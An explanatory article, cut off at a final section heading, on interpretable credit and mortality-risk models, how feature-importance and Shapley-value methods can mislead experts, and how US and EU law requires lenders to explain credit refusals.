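# Interpretable models in finance and healthcare, and how experts check which features a model relies on

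## Interpretable models, feature importance and what an expert can check

Banks and hospitals use statistical models to estimate risks from facts about a person, such as the chance that a borrower will fall behind on payments or that a patient will die in hospital. An interpretable model is one whose full calculation a person can read and follow. A black-box model is too complex to read directly, so explaining its output requires a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. This is often a list of the inputs, or features, that most affect the model's output. A doctor or credit analyst can then judge whether the list makes sense. This check catches some faults and misses others, depending on the kind of model and the method used to compute the list.

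A typical lending model comes from Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*. They used anonymised credit-bureau records of 10,459 people who had applied for a home equity line of credit to predict who would run more than 90 days overdue within two years. Their baseline was a scorecard, a model that adds up points for each attribute of an applicant. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, by Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), presents a points score that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital. It uses 15 variables, mostly measurements from the first 24 hours in intensive care.

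Several people have to understand each of these models, and their needs differ. The developer wants to find mistakes before release. The validator, who may be an internal auditor or an outside regulator, did not build the model and has to decide whether it is sound. Both are assessing the model as a whole. A credit officer is looking at one application, and Bücker and colleagues say the officer should know the key features behind a decision well enough to contest it. A nurse or physician is likewise looking at one patient. The applicant or patient is affected by the result but usually never sees the model.

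### How a scorecard, an additive model and a tree ensemble reach a risk

In the credit scorecard, everyone starts from 385 points. One of the 16 features is an external risk estimate, a summary of credit-bureau data. A value above 81.3 adds 14 points, and a value of 67.1 or less subtracts 11. A score of 500 means odds of 50 to 1 that the borrower pays on time, and every 20 points doubles those odds. A score of 385 therefore means odds of about 0.93 to 1, or a 52% chance of default, which is the default rate in the data. Anyone with the table and a calculator can work out that, if nothing else moved the score, the best band on the external estimate would lower that chance to about 40% and the worst would raise it to 61%.

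The intensive-care score works the same way. Age over 80 adds 13 points, ventilation adds 9, and a blood urea nitrogen reading above 64 (a sign of kidney trouble) adds 7. A patient with all three and zero on every other line has 29 points, which corresponds to a 1.5% risk of death in the conversion table. At 67 points the risk is 50%.

A generalized additive model replaces the bands with curves. *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced a widely used version under the name explainable boosting machine, gives the form as

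$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here β₀ is a starting value, each f_j is a curve for one feature, and g is a fixed conversion between the total and the predicted risk. To score a person, the software looks up one number on each curve and adds the numbers. A scorecard is a special case whose curves change in steps. Each curve involves a single feature, so a reader can plot it. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) shows such a plot from a model of intensive-care deaths, where risk is high for patients with poor blood oxygenation and falls as oxygenation improves. Some of these models add a few pairwise terms, which a reader can inspect as heat maps.

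A boosted tree ensemble also adds up numbers. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether debt exceeds some amount, that ends in a leaf with a score. *XGBoost* (2016) describes a popular version, in which the prediction is the sum of the leaf scores from all the trees. One leaf can depend on several features at once, and there may be thousands of trees. Bücker and colleagues tried an ensemble of 10,000. Nobody can read off the effect of income in such a model, because that effect differs from tree to tree and between kinds of applicant.

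An additive model can be large and still readable, because an expert can examine each feature's contribution separately. Zhu and colleagues counted about a thousand splits in their additive models, roughly as many as in their boosted trees, whereas their own scores used at most 82 parameters.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also calls a model a black box if its owner keeps it secret. By that definition, even a short scorecard is a black box to the applicant if the lender won't publish it. She also says that interpretability comes in degrees and depends on the field, and argues that complex models often predict no better than simple ones on tabular data with meaningful features.

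The two models here mostly support her view. Bücker and colleagues found the more complex models only slightly better than the scorecard, and the best was a logistic regression with smooth curves. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, random forests (another kind of tree ensemble) were the most accurate, but they used about a million parameters. Still, these are two tidy datasets, and the credit scorecard needed careful manual preparation. Bücker and colleagues expect machine learning to gain an advantage as lenders start using transaction records and other messier data.

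### Coefficients, shuffling and Shapley values

Feature importance measures how much an input contributes to a model's predictions, either for one case (local) or across many (global). There are several ways to compute it, and they can rank the same features differently.

In a linear model, the obvious measure of a feature's importance is its coefficient, once the analyst has put all features on a common scale. For a scorecard, Bücker and colleagues used the range of points from a feature's worst band to its best. This measure is simple, but it shows how much a feature could change an applicant's score, not how much it usually does. For example, the share of an applicant's accounts that are instalment loans spans 33 points, so it ranks above the external risk estimate, which spans 25. But most of the 33-point range comes from a 29-point penalty that applies to only 1.1% of applicants.

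Permutation importance works on any model. Take one column of the data, say income, and shuffle it so that each applicant gets somebody else's income. Then run the model again and see how much worse it predicts. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write it as

$$VI_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ L(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})) - L(y_i, f(x_i)) \right]$$

where L is the error on person i, f is the model, and the superscript marks the data with column j shuffled. In the boosted credit model the top feature was again the external risk estimate. Shuffling it raised the error from 0.25 to over 0.28, where the error is the chance that the model puts a random defaulter and a random non-defaulter in the wrong order. For an ordinary linear model the expected result is proportional to the squared coefficient times the spread of the feature, so here the two measures agree on the ranking.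 They also agree in losing something: a square has no sign, and permutation importance cannot show whether a feature raises risk or lowers it.

Shapley values do keep the sign, and they explain one prediction at a time. The idea comes from game theory, as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to features under the name SHAP, now a common software family for estimating the values. The share of feature i is

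$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

F is the full set of features, S is any subset without feature i, and v(S) is the model's expected prediction given only the features in S. The bracket is the change in v when feature i joins S. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. So the formula averages feature i's effect over every order of adding the features.

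For example, suppose a model uses two features, income and debt, and gives an average applicant a 10% risk of default. For one particular applicant, the estimated risk is 14% given only their income, 20% given only their debt, and 30% given both.

| Order of revealing the features | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 14 − 10 = 4 | 30 − 14 = 16 |
| Debt, then income | 30 − 20 = 10 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
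| Average | **7** | **13** |

Income gets 7 points and debt 13, which add up to the 20-point rise from 10% to 30%. Lundberg and Lee chose the method partly because its shares add up in this way. They also proved that no other additive attribution method meets this condition along with two others, one of which is that a feature's share should not fall when its contribution to the model rises or stays the same.

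In this example, low income alone adds 4 points and high debt alone adds 10. Together they add 20, and the formula splits the extra 6 equally between them. Someone who sees only "income 7, debt 13" can't tell that the combination mattered.

The number of subsets doubles with every feature, and the 23 features in the credit data have more than eight million subsets. In practice, SHAP therefore usually estimates the values by sampling or uses the structure of the model to calculate them. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the person's value for that feature and the average. Analysts commonly rank features across the whole model by averaging the absolute SHAP values over many people. The 10% baseline is an average over a comparison group, and the choice of group matters when a lender has to give reasons for a refusal.

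### Correlated features share credit, and sometimes swap it

The features in a credit or medical file are seldom independent, so importance measures that shuffle one feature's values can mislead. Hooker and Mentch point out that shuffling pregnancy status in a dataset that also records sex creates pregnant men for the model to score. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the example of retired children. The training data contain no such people, so the model's predictions for them are unreliable, and the importance score partly reflects those errors.

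The resulting error tends to overstate the importance of correlated features. Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a known equation with ten features, five of them with equal true weight, and correlated two of those five at 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a larger true weight. Plain linear models kept the correct order.

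Borgonovo and colleagues find the same weakness in the usual way of computing SHAP. One of their remedies is to shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict, after a transformation that keeps the new points inside the range of the data. This avoids describing people who couldn't exist, but the score then measures only the information that no other feature provides, so two near-duplicate features may both look dispensable.

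Shapley values depend on what it means not to "know" a feature. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two definitions in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* The interventional version fills in the missing feature from the population at large, ignoring its links with the known features, while the observational version uses values that fit the known features. The paper's toy model adds one times the first feature, two times the second and three times the third. For a person with the value 1 on each feature, where the average is 0, both versions give credits of 1, 2 and 3 if the features are independent. If the last two features have a correlation of 0.9, the observational credits become 1, 2.45 and 2.55, though the model has not changed.

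In a starker example from health records, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. The interventional version correctly gave body mass index no credit, since the model never used it. The observational version gave it some because it is correlated with waist size and the other inputs.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, a critique from the same year, concludes that Shapley-value explanations do not in general serve the purposes people want them for, and advises against them outside narrow settings. Chen and colleagues reply that the interventional and observational versions suit different purposes. They tested this on loans by letting hypothetical applicants reset their top-ranked features to the average. The model's estimated risk of default fell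 much faster when applicants followed the interventional ranking. In a search for the genes behind a simulated drug response, the observational ranking identified more of the true genes.

The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it puts a burden on the reader of a SHAP chart, who has to know which version produced it. (Two is a low count: Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight with fraud analysts.)

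Retraining a model can also shift importance from one feature to another. Lasso, a linear method that sets many coefficients to zero, tends to keep a few features from a correlated group and drop the rest. Elastic net, a related method, spreads the weight among them. Two models can predict about equally well with different features at the top, so a ranking describes one fitted model, and an expert may learn little from it about the disease or the loan.

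### Importance is not causation

A model that predicts well will use any feature that correlates with the outcome, whether the feature is a cause or an effect. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) gives the example of chest pain and lung cancer. Chest pain gets credit for predicting the cancer because patients with the disease tend to have it, but the pain is an effect. Painkillers would lower the model's estimate without affecting the tumour.

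Bücker and colleagues describe the same problem in lending. Banks often add a second debtor to a loan when the first applicant looks too weak alone. Loans with two debtors may therefore default more often in past data, and a model trained on that data will give them lower scores. An applicant could then raise their score by removing the person who had agreed to share the liability, which is the opposite of what the bank wants. For the same reason, the loan experiment above can show that resetting a feature lowers the model's estimate of default, but not whether the borrower would be more likely to repay.

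A feature can be rated as important even if it has no link to the outcome. Suppose a blood test reads high in sick patients, but also whenever one particular laboratory machine runs it. The machine has nothing to do with the illness, but a good model will use the information about which machine ran the test to correct the reading. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows that such effects can arise with as few as two features, and that no amount of data will reveal them without knowledge of how the data came about. This is a fair reason to ask a doctor, who may well have that knowledge when a statistician does not.

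### Faithful, plausible and useful

An explanation can be good in three separate ways. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model computes. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what an expert already believes. Usefulness is whether it helps the expert find a fault or make a better decision.

Suppose a hospital model relies on which ward a patient came from, because the sickest patients in the training data happened to come from one ward. An explanation that lists age and blood pressure is plausible but unfaithful, so doctors will accept it and the fault will remain. An explanation that ranks the ward first is faithful but implausible. This is probably the most useful kind, because someone will ask why the model uses the ward. If a sound model's explanation correctly attributes a ventilated 85-year-old's high risk to age and ventilation, it is both faithful and plausible,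 but the doctor already knew it.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, at least when it has legal consequences, as when a judge relies on it. Expert review is weakest against such explanations because an expert can judge plausibility directly but can only infer faithfulness.

The plausibility of an explanation is weak evidence that it describes the model accurately. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a primer for clinical researchers, explains one heart patient's low estimated risk with SHAP and with LIME, a method that fits a small linear model to the black box around a single case. SHAP gave the type of chest pain as the largest reason for the low estimate, at −0.15. LIME gave chest pain only −0.02 and ranked the absence of pain during exercise first,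 at −0.13. A cardiologist could accept either explanation and could not tell from the two charts which one describes the model better.

Measuring faithfulness directly is difficult. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) scores a simple stand-in model by how often its output matches the black box's on cases near the one in question. This is a reasonable test of the outputs, but Rudin's objection applies, because a stand-in can match the predictions while using different features. In her example, a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. A stand-in could reproduce its predictions fairly well from race, which is correlated with both, and then wrongly explain that the person is high-risk because they are black.

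*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that one can assess faithfulness only against a definite claim about the model. In the body mass index case, the same bar on the chart can mean that the model uses body mass index, which is false, or that knowing someone's body mass index changes what we should expect the model to output, which is true.

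### What an expert can judge from a ranking

The direction of a feature's effect is the easiest thing for an expert to check, provided the method reports it. A credit analyst who sees that a history of missed payments *lowers* the estimated risk knows that something needs explaining. Coefficients and Shapley values show direction, but permutation importance does not, nor does the usual importance score for tree models, which adds up how much each feature's splits improve the fit.

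The size of a feature's contribution is a less reliable check. An expert can reasonably question a model that ranks a minor laboratory value above age, but the ranking may reflect how importance was divided among correlated features, and few doctors could say how many points of risk a blood test should contribute.

A feature missing from a model may be a real omission, or another feature may provide similar information. Zhu and colleagues' 15-variable score leaves out creatinine, a standard marker of kidney function. But it includes urine output and blood urea nitrogen, which also reflect kidney function, so the omission is probably harmless.

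A feature that seems absurd is the most valuable thing an expert can find in the ranking. It may be spurious, meaning that it predicts the outcome in the training data for a reason that will not hold in use. It may also be like the laboratory machine, which looks odd but is a valid predictor. The ranking shows the expert which features to investigate, but telling the two cases apart requires knowledge of how the hospital or bank recorded the data.

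Padmanabhan and colleagues note that a feature-importance ranking doesn't show the value at which a feature starts to matter or how it interacts with other features. The ranking also isn't evidence that the model is accurate. In their demonstration on 1,189 heart-disease records, a random forest and a logistic regression both ranked the slope of the ST segment (part of the heart tracing) and the type of chest pain near the top, much as a cardiologist would. But the researchers held back no records for testing, and they say that agreement with cardiology does not make a model clinically valid.

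A readable model is more useful to an expert than a ranking of features because the expert can see the shape of a feature's effect and correct it. When Bücker and colleagues used an algorithm to divide "months since the most recent missed payment" into bands, the default rate did not consistently rise or fall across the bands. The rules for the dataset required a consistent trend, so they merged two of the bands by hand. Zhu and colleagues let users impose the same kind of rule during training, for instance that risk may never fall as bilirubin rises, and found that models with such constraints predicted better on patients from other hospitals.

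Even with a black box, an analyst can plot how the average prediction changes as a single feature varies. For the boosted credit model, this curve bent the wrong way at extreme values of the external risk estimate. An analyst would notice the bend but could not tell from the plot whether it reflected a real pattern that the scorecard missed or noise from a few unusual applicants.

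## Reasons a lender must give for refusing credit

A US lender that refuses an application has to tell the applicant why. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1970s civil-rights law, and from Regulation B, which implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending, maintains the regulation and publishes an official commentary on it. The commentary describes what counts as a reason and how to calculate one.

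### What the notice must contain

A lender must report its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. Under the CFPB's manual for its examiners, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), a refusal must be in writing. This adverse action notice either gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The 30-day limit also applies when a lender takes adverse action on an existing account, such as cutting a credit limit. Businesses with more than $1 million in revenue get written reasons only if they ask.

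Under Regulation B, as reproduced by Lexaris, a lender may not just cite its internal policies or tell the applicant that they failed to reach the qualifying score. So the model's output does not count as a reason, and the lender has to find its reasons in the inputs.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If a scoring system produced the refusal, the lender may name only factors in that system and must include every one that was a principal reason. It gives the example of the age of the applicant's car, which the notice must include if it was the reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The stated reasons must therefore be faithful to the lender's decision, even when other reasons would seem more plausible.

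The commentary does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. An applicant may therefore receive a list of four short phrases without any numbers.

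Many refusals involve more than a score. Some lenders automatically refuse applicants whose file contains, say, a bankruptcy, and they must then disclose that specific factor. Others combine a model with a credit officer's judgement, and the reasons come from whichever stage the applicant failed. If the score is borderline and the officer then refuses, the reasons must come from both stages, so the lender needs an explanation of the model and a record of what the officer looked at.

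A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when the lender relied on information from outside its own files and the application, such as a credit bureau's report. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and, in order of their effect, up to four key factors that lowered that person's score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The Federal Reserve Board, which was then responsible for Regulation B, added the score disclosure to the model notices in August 2011.

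The key factors and the ECOA reasons can differ. An applicant's bureau score might be low because of high card balances, while the lender refused the loan because the applicant's income would not cover the payments. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender that lists the key factors behind the score must still give its reasons for the decision. But the key factors can help when an ECOA reason is uninformative. If a lender used Bücker and colleagues' scorecard and gave "external risk estimate" as a reason, the applicant would learn very little from it and more from the factors behind that estimate.

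According to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), when a lender refuses a borrower after reviewing their rental history, the borrower's rights under the FCRA depend on how the lender obtained the record.

### Finding the reasons in a scorecard

A scorecard makes the duty to give reasons easy to meet because it gives points for each factor. The lender only has to decide what to compare those points with, since fifteen points for account age could be low or high depending on what other applicants get.

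Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender may compare the applicant either with applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark or with all applicants. For each factor, the lender subtracts the applicant's points from the group's average. The lender then gives the factors with the largest shortfalls as the reasons.

Suppose a scorecard gives points for each of three factors: card utilisation (the share of the applicant's card limits in use), account age, and recent inquiries (how often lenders have recently checked the applicant's file). More points are better.

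| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 | **20** |
| Account age | 15 | 32 | **17** | 28 | 13 |
| Recent inquiries | 30 | 36 | 6 | 38 | 8 |
| Total | 65 | 98 | 33 | 106 | 41 |

The applicant's main problem is account age if the lender compares them with people who barely passed, but card utilisation if it compares them with all applicants. The applicant and the scorecard are the same in both cases, and the lender may use either comparison.

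The reversal happens because people who just passed have unusually high balances for approved applicants and partly make up for them with older accounts. Compared with that group, this applicant's balances are fairly ordinary, but the short credit history stands out. If the notice is meant to show what kept the applicant from being approved, the group that just passed seems the better comparison. The average of all applicants includes many people who passed easily, and an applicant doesn't need to match them to get a loan.

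With three factors, a lender could list them all, and the choice of group would affect only their order. The scorecard of Bücker and colleagues has 16 features, so the choice of group could determine which four the lender tells the applicant about.

Under the commentary, a lender may also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either comparison. This standard is loose because the two comparisons can produce different top reasons.

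Correlated features can also keep an important reason out of the notice. Suppose the scorecard had three more factors, all recording late payments in slightly different ways, and the applicant scored 7 points below the average for applicants who just passed on each. The applicant would lose 21 points for late payments in total, more than for account age. But each of the three factors would rank below both account age and card utilisation, so a notice with two reasons would not mention late payments. A lender could avoid this by adding up the points lost on related factors before ranking them, which the commentary neither requires nor forbids.

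Even with a correct list of reasons, an applicant may not know how to get approved. If the pass mark in the example is 95, this applicant is 30 points short. Raising account age to the level of those who just passed would bring the total to 82, and bringing utilisation to the average of all applicants would bring it to 85. The applicant would need both changes, and while they can pay down a card balance within months, they can only wait for an account to get older. A notice that reads "account age, card utilisation, recent inquiries" leaves out both facts.

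### Shapley values need the same comparison group

The commentary's calculation is a special case of the Shapley value. In a scorecard, let β₀ be the starting value and f_j(x_j) the applicant's points on factor j. If the software knows only the factors in a set S, the interventional version of SHAP fills in the others from the comparison group, so the expected score is

$$v(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j \notin S} \bar f_j$$

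where f̄_j is the group's average points on factor j. Revealing factor i replaces f̄_i with f_i(x_i) and leaves everything else alone. The change is the same whichever factors are already in S, so averaging over all orders makes no difference:

$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \bar f_i$$

This is the shortfall in the table with a minus sign. SHAP gives −10, −17 and −6 when the comparison group is the people who barely passed, and −20, −13 and −8 when it is all applicants. A lender that runs SHAP on a scorecard therefore gets the reasons the commentary describes, if it uses one of the commentary's comparison groups. The same is true of a generalized additive model without pairwise terms.

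A boosted tree ensemble has no separate points for each factor, so the lender can't do the subtraction. The lender can still calculate Shapley values, but it has to choose a comparison group, and that choice can again reverse the reasons.

Suppose a black-box model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 36%, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%. The applicant is using 90% of their card limits and has a one-year-old account. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each comparison group is a single person. One was barely approved, is using 70% of their limits and has an eight-year-old account. The other is a typical applicant who is using 30% of their limits and has a three-year-old account.

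| | Barely approved | Typical applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the comparison person | 18% | 8% |
| With the applicant's utilisation only | 22% | 26% |
| With the applicant's account age only | 28% | 12% |
| With both | 36% | 36% |
| Shapley value of utilisation | (4 + 8) / 2 = 6 | (18 + 24) / 2 = **21** |
| Shapley value of account age | (10 + 14) / 2 = **12** | (4 + 10) / 2 = 7 |

Account age is the top reason in one column and utilisation in the other. A real comparison group has thousands of people, but the software repeats the calculation for each one and averages the results.

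Analysts often use a sample of the training data as the comparison group, but this may be a poor choice for a lender. A lender only learns whether people repay if it lends to them, so its training data may consist mostly of past borrowers. The commentary's groups are all applicants and those who narrowly passed, so the lender would have to show that its reasons are substantially similar to those it would get using one of these groups. It isn't obvious how to show this for a model without points, because the commentary defines both of its methods in terms of points.

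The lender also has to choose a version of the Shapley value, and the commentary is clearer on this choice. It forbids a notice from naming a factor that is not in the scoring system. A notice based on the observational version could break this rule, because that version can attribute a decision to a factor the model doesn't use, as it did with body mass index in the health example. The interventional version attributes nothing to such factors. Its values still depend partly on unrealistic combinations of features, but a lender can defend them as a description of the model.

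A lender can also be more certain of its reasons with a scorecard, because the shortfalls are exact. A black box's Shapley values are often estimated from samples, so two factors with similar values can swap places from one run to the next. Vendors sell tools that pick the reasons, and researchers have tested whether those tools pick the right ones by using models with known answers.

### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

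For three years the CFPB explicitly held that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) set out this position and did not accept a lender's failure to understand its own model as a defence. A footnote added that post hoc explanations only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. This gave lenders a reason to use interpretable models, though the footnote did not require them to.

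In Circular 2023-03, issued the following year, the CFPB warned lenders not to choose the closest reason from the checklist in Regulation B's sample forms if the real reason was more specific. For example, if a lender cut a customer's credit line because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would be too vague.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed on its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The regulation they interpreted did not change. It still requires accurate reasons and makes no exception for complicated models, and it is hard to read it as excusing a lender who can't say why it refused someone. But a lender can no longer point its engineers to a federal document stating that a complicated model is no excuse, and the agency may be less inclined to bring such cases.

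Applicants can sue, and according to the CFPB's examination manual, punitive damages can reach $10,000 in an individual case. In a class action the limit is $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. The regulation excuses inadvertent mechanical, electronic and clerical errors if the lender had reasonable procedures and corrects the errors promptly. A lender would probably struggle to use that excuse if it deliberately chose an explanation method that turned out to name the wrong factors.

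The CFPB made a larger change to Regulation B in 2026. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), appeared on 22 April and took effect on 21 July. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination if it harmed a protected group more than others and the lender had no adequate business justification. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for disadvantaged groups.

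The rule does not change the duty to give reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, strongly opposes the rule, but its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists adverse action notices among the parts that remain unchanged. The CFPB's July 2026 examination manual, which describes the April amendments, also sets out the notice duty in full.

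A second rule, from 1 May 2026, changes the data that lenders must report about small-business loans. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the agency removed the reasons for denial from that data. The rule doesn't change the applicant's notice, so a refused small business can still get its own reasons, but outsiders lose a way to see which reasons lenders give most often.

The end of the effects test makes it harder to challenge a lender's use of a suspicious feature under Regulation B. Suppose a lender's reasons show that its model relies heavily on gaps in employment, which are more common in some protected groups. Before July 2026, an applicant could have challenged this without proving that the lender meant to discriminate. Now the regulation covers such a proxy only if the lender designed or applied it with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people by a protected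 characteristic. NCLC notes that claims based on effects remain available for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and for other loans under some state laws. PYMNTS reported that the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records in underwriting can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. A bank's reviewers therefore still have good reason to ask about such a feature.

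Two lawsuits challenge the April rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the new rule applies while the case continues. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the parties will exchange briefs until 12 January 2027, and expects the losing side to appeal. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Both suits concern the same three changes, and the rulings on them should not affect the notice duty.

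States can add their own duties. From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Seeing the data can reveal errors that reason codes miss. In the scorecard example, the applicant's 15 points for account age might come from a record that omits their oldest account. The notice would still list "account age", which accurately describes what the model did, but an applicant who sees the recorded date can spot the error.

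### European rights to an explanation

European law addresses explanations for credit refusals through data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Article 15 gives people the right to meaningful information about the logic behind these decisions. For years it was unclear how these rules applied to credit bureaus, which calculate scores but leave lending decisions to others.

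In a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract (C-634/21). A woman who had been refused credit had asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores in general, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision. Under that interpretation, nobody would have to explain the score, because the bureau would not be making a decision and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

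The next case was about what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025 (C-203/22), the Court held that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" (quoted in SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026) so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every computational step meets this standard.

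A bare list in the American style, such as "account age, card utilisation", would probably fail this test, because the applicant learns which data the lender used but not how it used them. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. In the scorecard example, the lender might explain that lower card balances alone would not have led to an approval, but lower balances and older accounts together would have. This is more useful than a ranking, and a lender can also produce it for a black box by changing the inputs and running the model again.

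The ruling also requires a company that considers the information a trade secret to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. European applicants can therefore challenge a secret scorecard, though the process is not quick.

SmarterArticles doubts that people will gain much from the ruling. It cites 2026 work by three researchers in Germany, who argue that the most popular explanation methods cannot, for mathematical reasons, show whether a decision was wrong. That seems right for Shapley values, which divide up the model's output whether or not the output is correct. An applicant can still use them as a lead on which record or rule to question.

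The EU has since added rights specifically for borrowers in the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender assesses a consumer's creditworthiness by automated means, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. The consumer can also give their own view and have the lender review the decision.

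### The AI Act and its dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Three of its articles deal with explanations, and each protects a different person.

When a lender uses a system somebody else built, Article 13 requires the builder to make the system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

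Article 14 requires that the person who oversees the system, such as a credit officer, be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when it is wrong. The article mentions that interpretation tools can help, but does not require evidence that they do.

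Article 86 gives applicants the right to ask a lender for a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the lender based the decision on the system's output and the decision seriously affects the applicant in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person had the final say. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so for many loans it may add little to the Consumer Credit Directive.

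These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the high-risk duties for credit scoring, including Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027. It is less clear whether the regulation also delayed Article 86. The delay that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 covered only the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. If the final regulation kept to that scope, Article 86 has applied since August 2026.

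Article 86 may still have little effect before December 2027. It applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, the rule that makes credit scoring high-risk, is in the part of the Act that the Commission wanted to delay. A lender could argue that no credit model counts as high-risk yet. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring. Until a court decides, applicants can more safely rely on the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

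### No required type of model

None of these laws requires lenders to use a particular type of model. The CFPB's manual says that Regulation B "neither requires nor endorses any particular method of credit analysis". The regulation does distinguish between scoring systems that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" and all others, which it classes as judgemental. Lenders whose system meets this standard may use an applicant's age as a predictor, as long as they don't count old age against anyone. Because the standard concerns statistical quality, a tree ensemble could meet it even if a crude scorecard didn't.

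The GDPR concerns what the company tells the person, so using a readable model does not guarantee compliance either. A lender that simply sent a rejected applicant its scorecard's points table might not have explained the decision in the Court's sense, even though a credit analyst could understand the table. A lender with a black-box model can comply if it can accurately work out how the applicant's data affected the result and explain this in plain words.

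The AI Act comes closest to treating models differently by type, because its definition of an AI system excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A points table that a bank's credit committee drew up from experience would fall outside the Act, so none of the three articles would apply to it. Most modern scorecards are harder to classify, because people choose the features and the bands but a statistical method sets the points.

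## How banks validate models under the 2011 and 2026 US guidance

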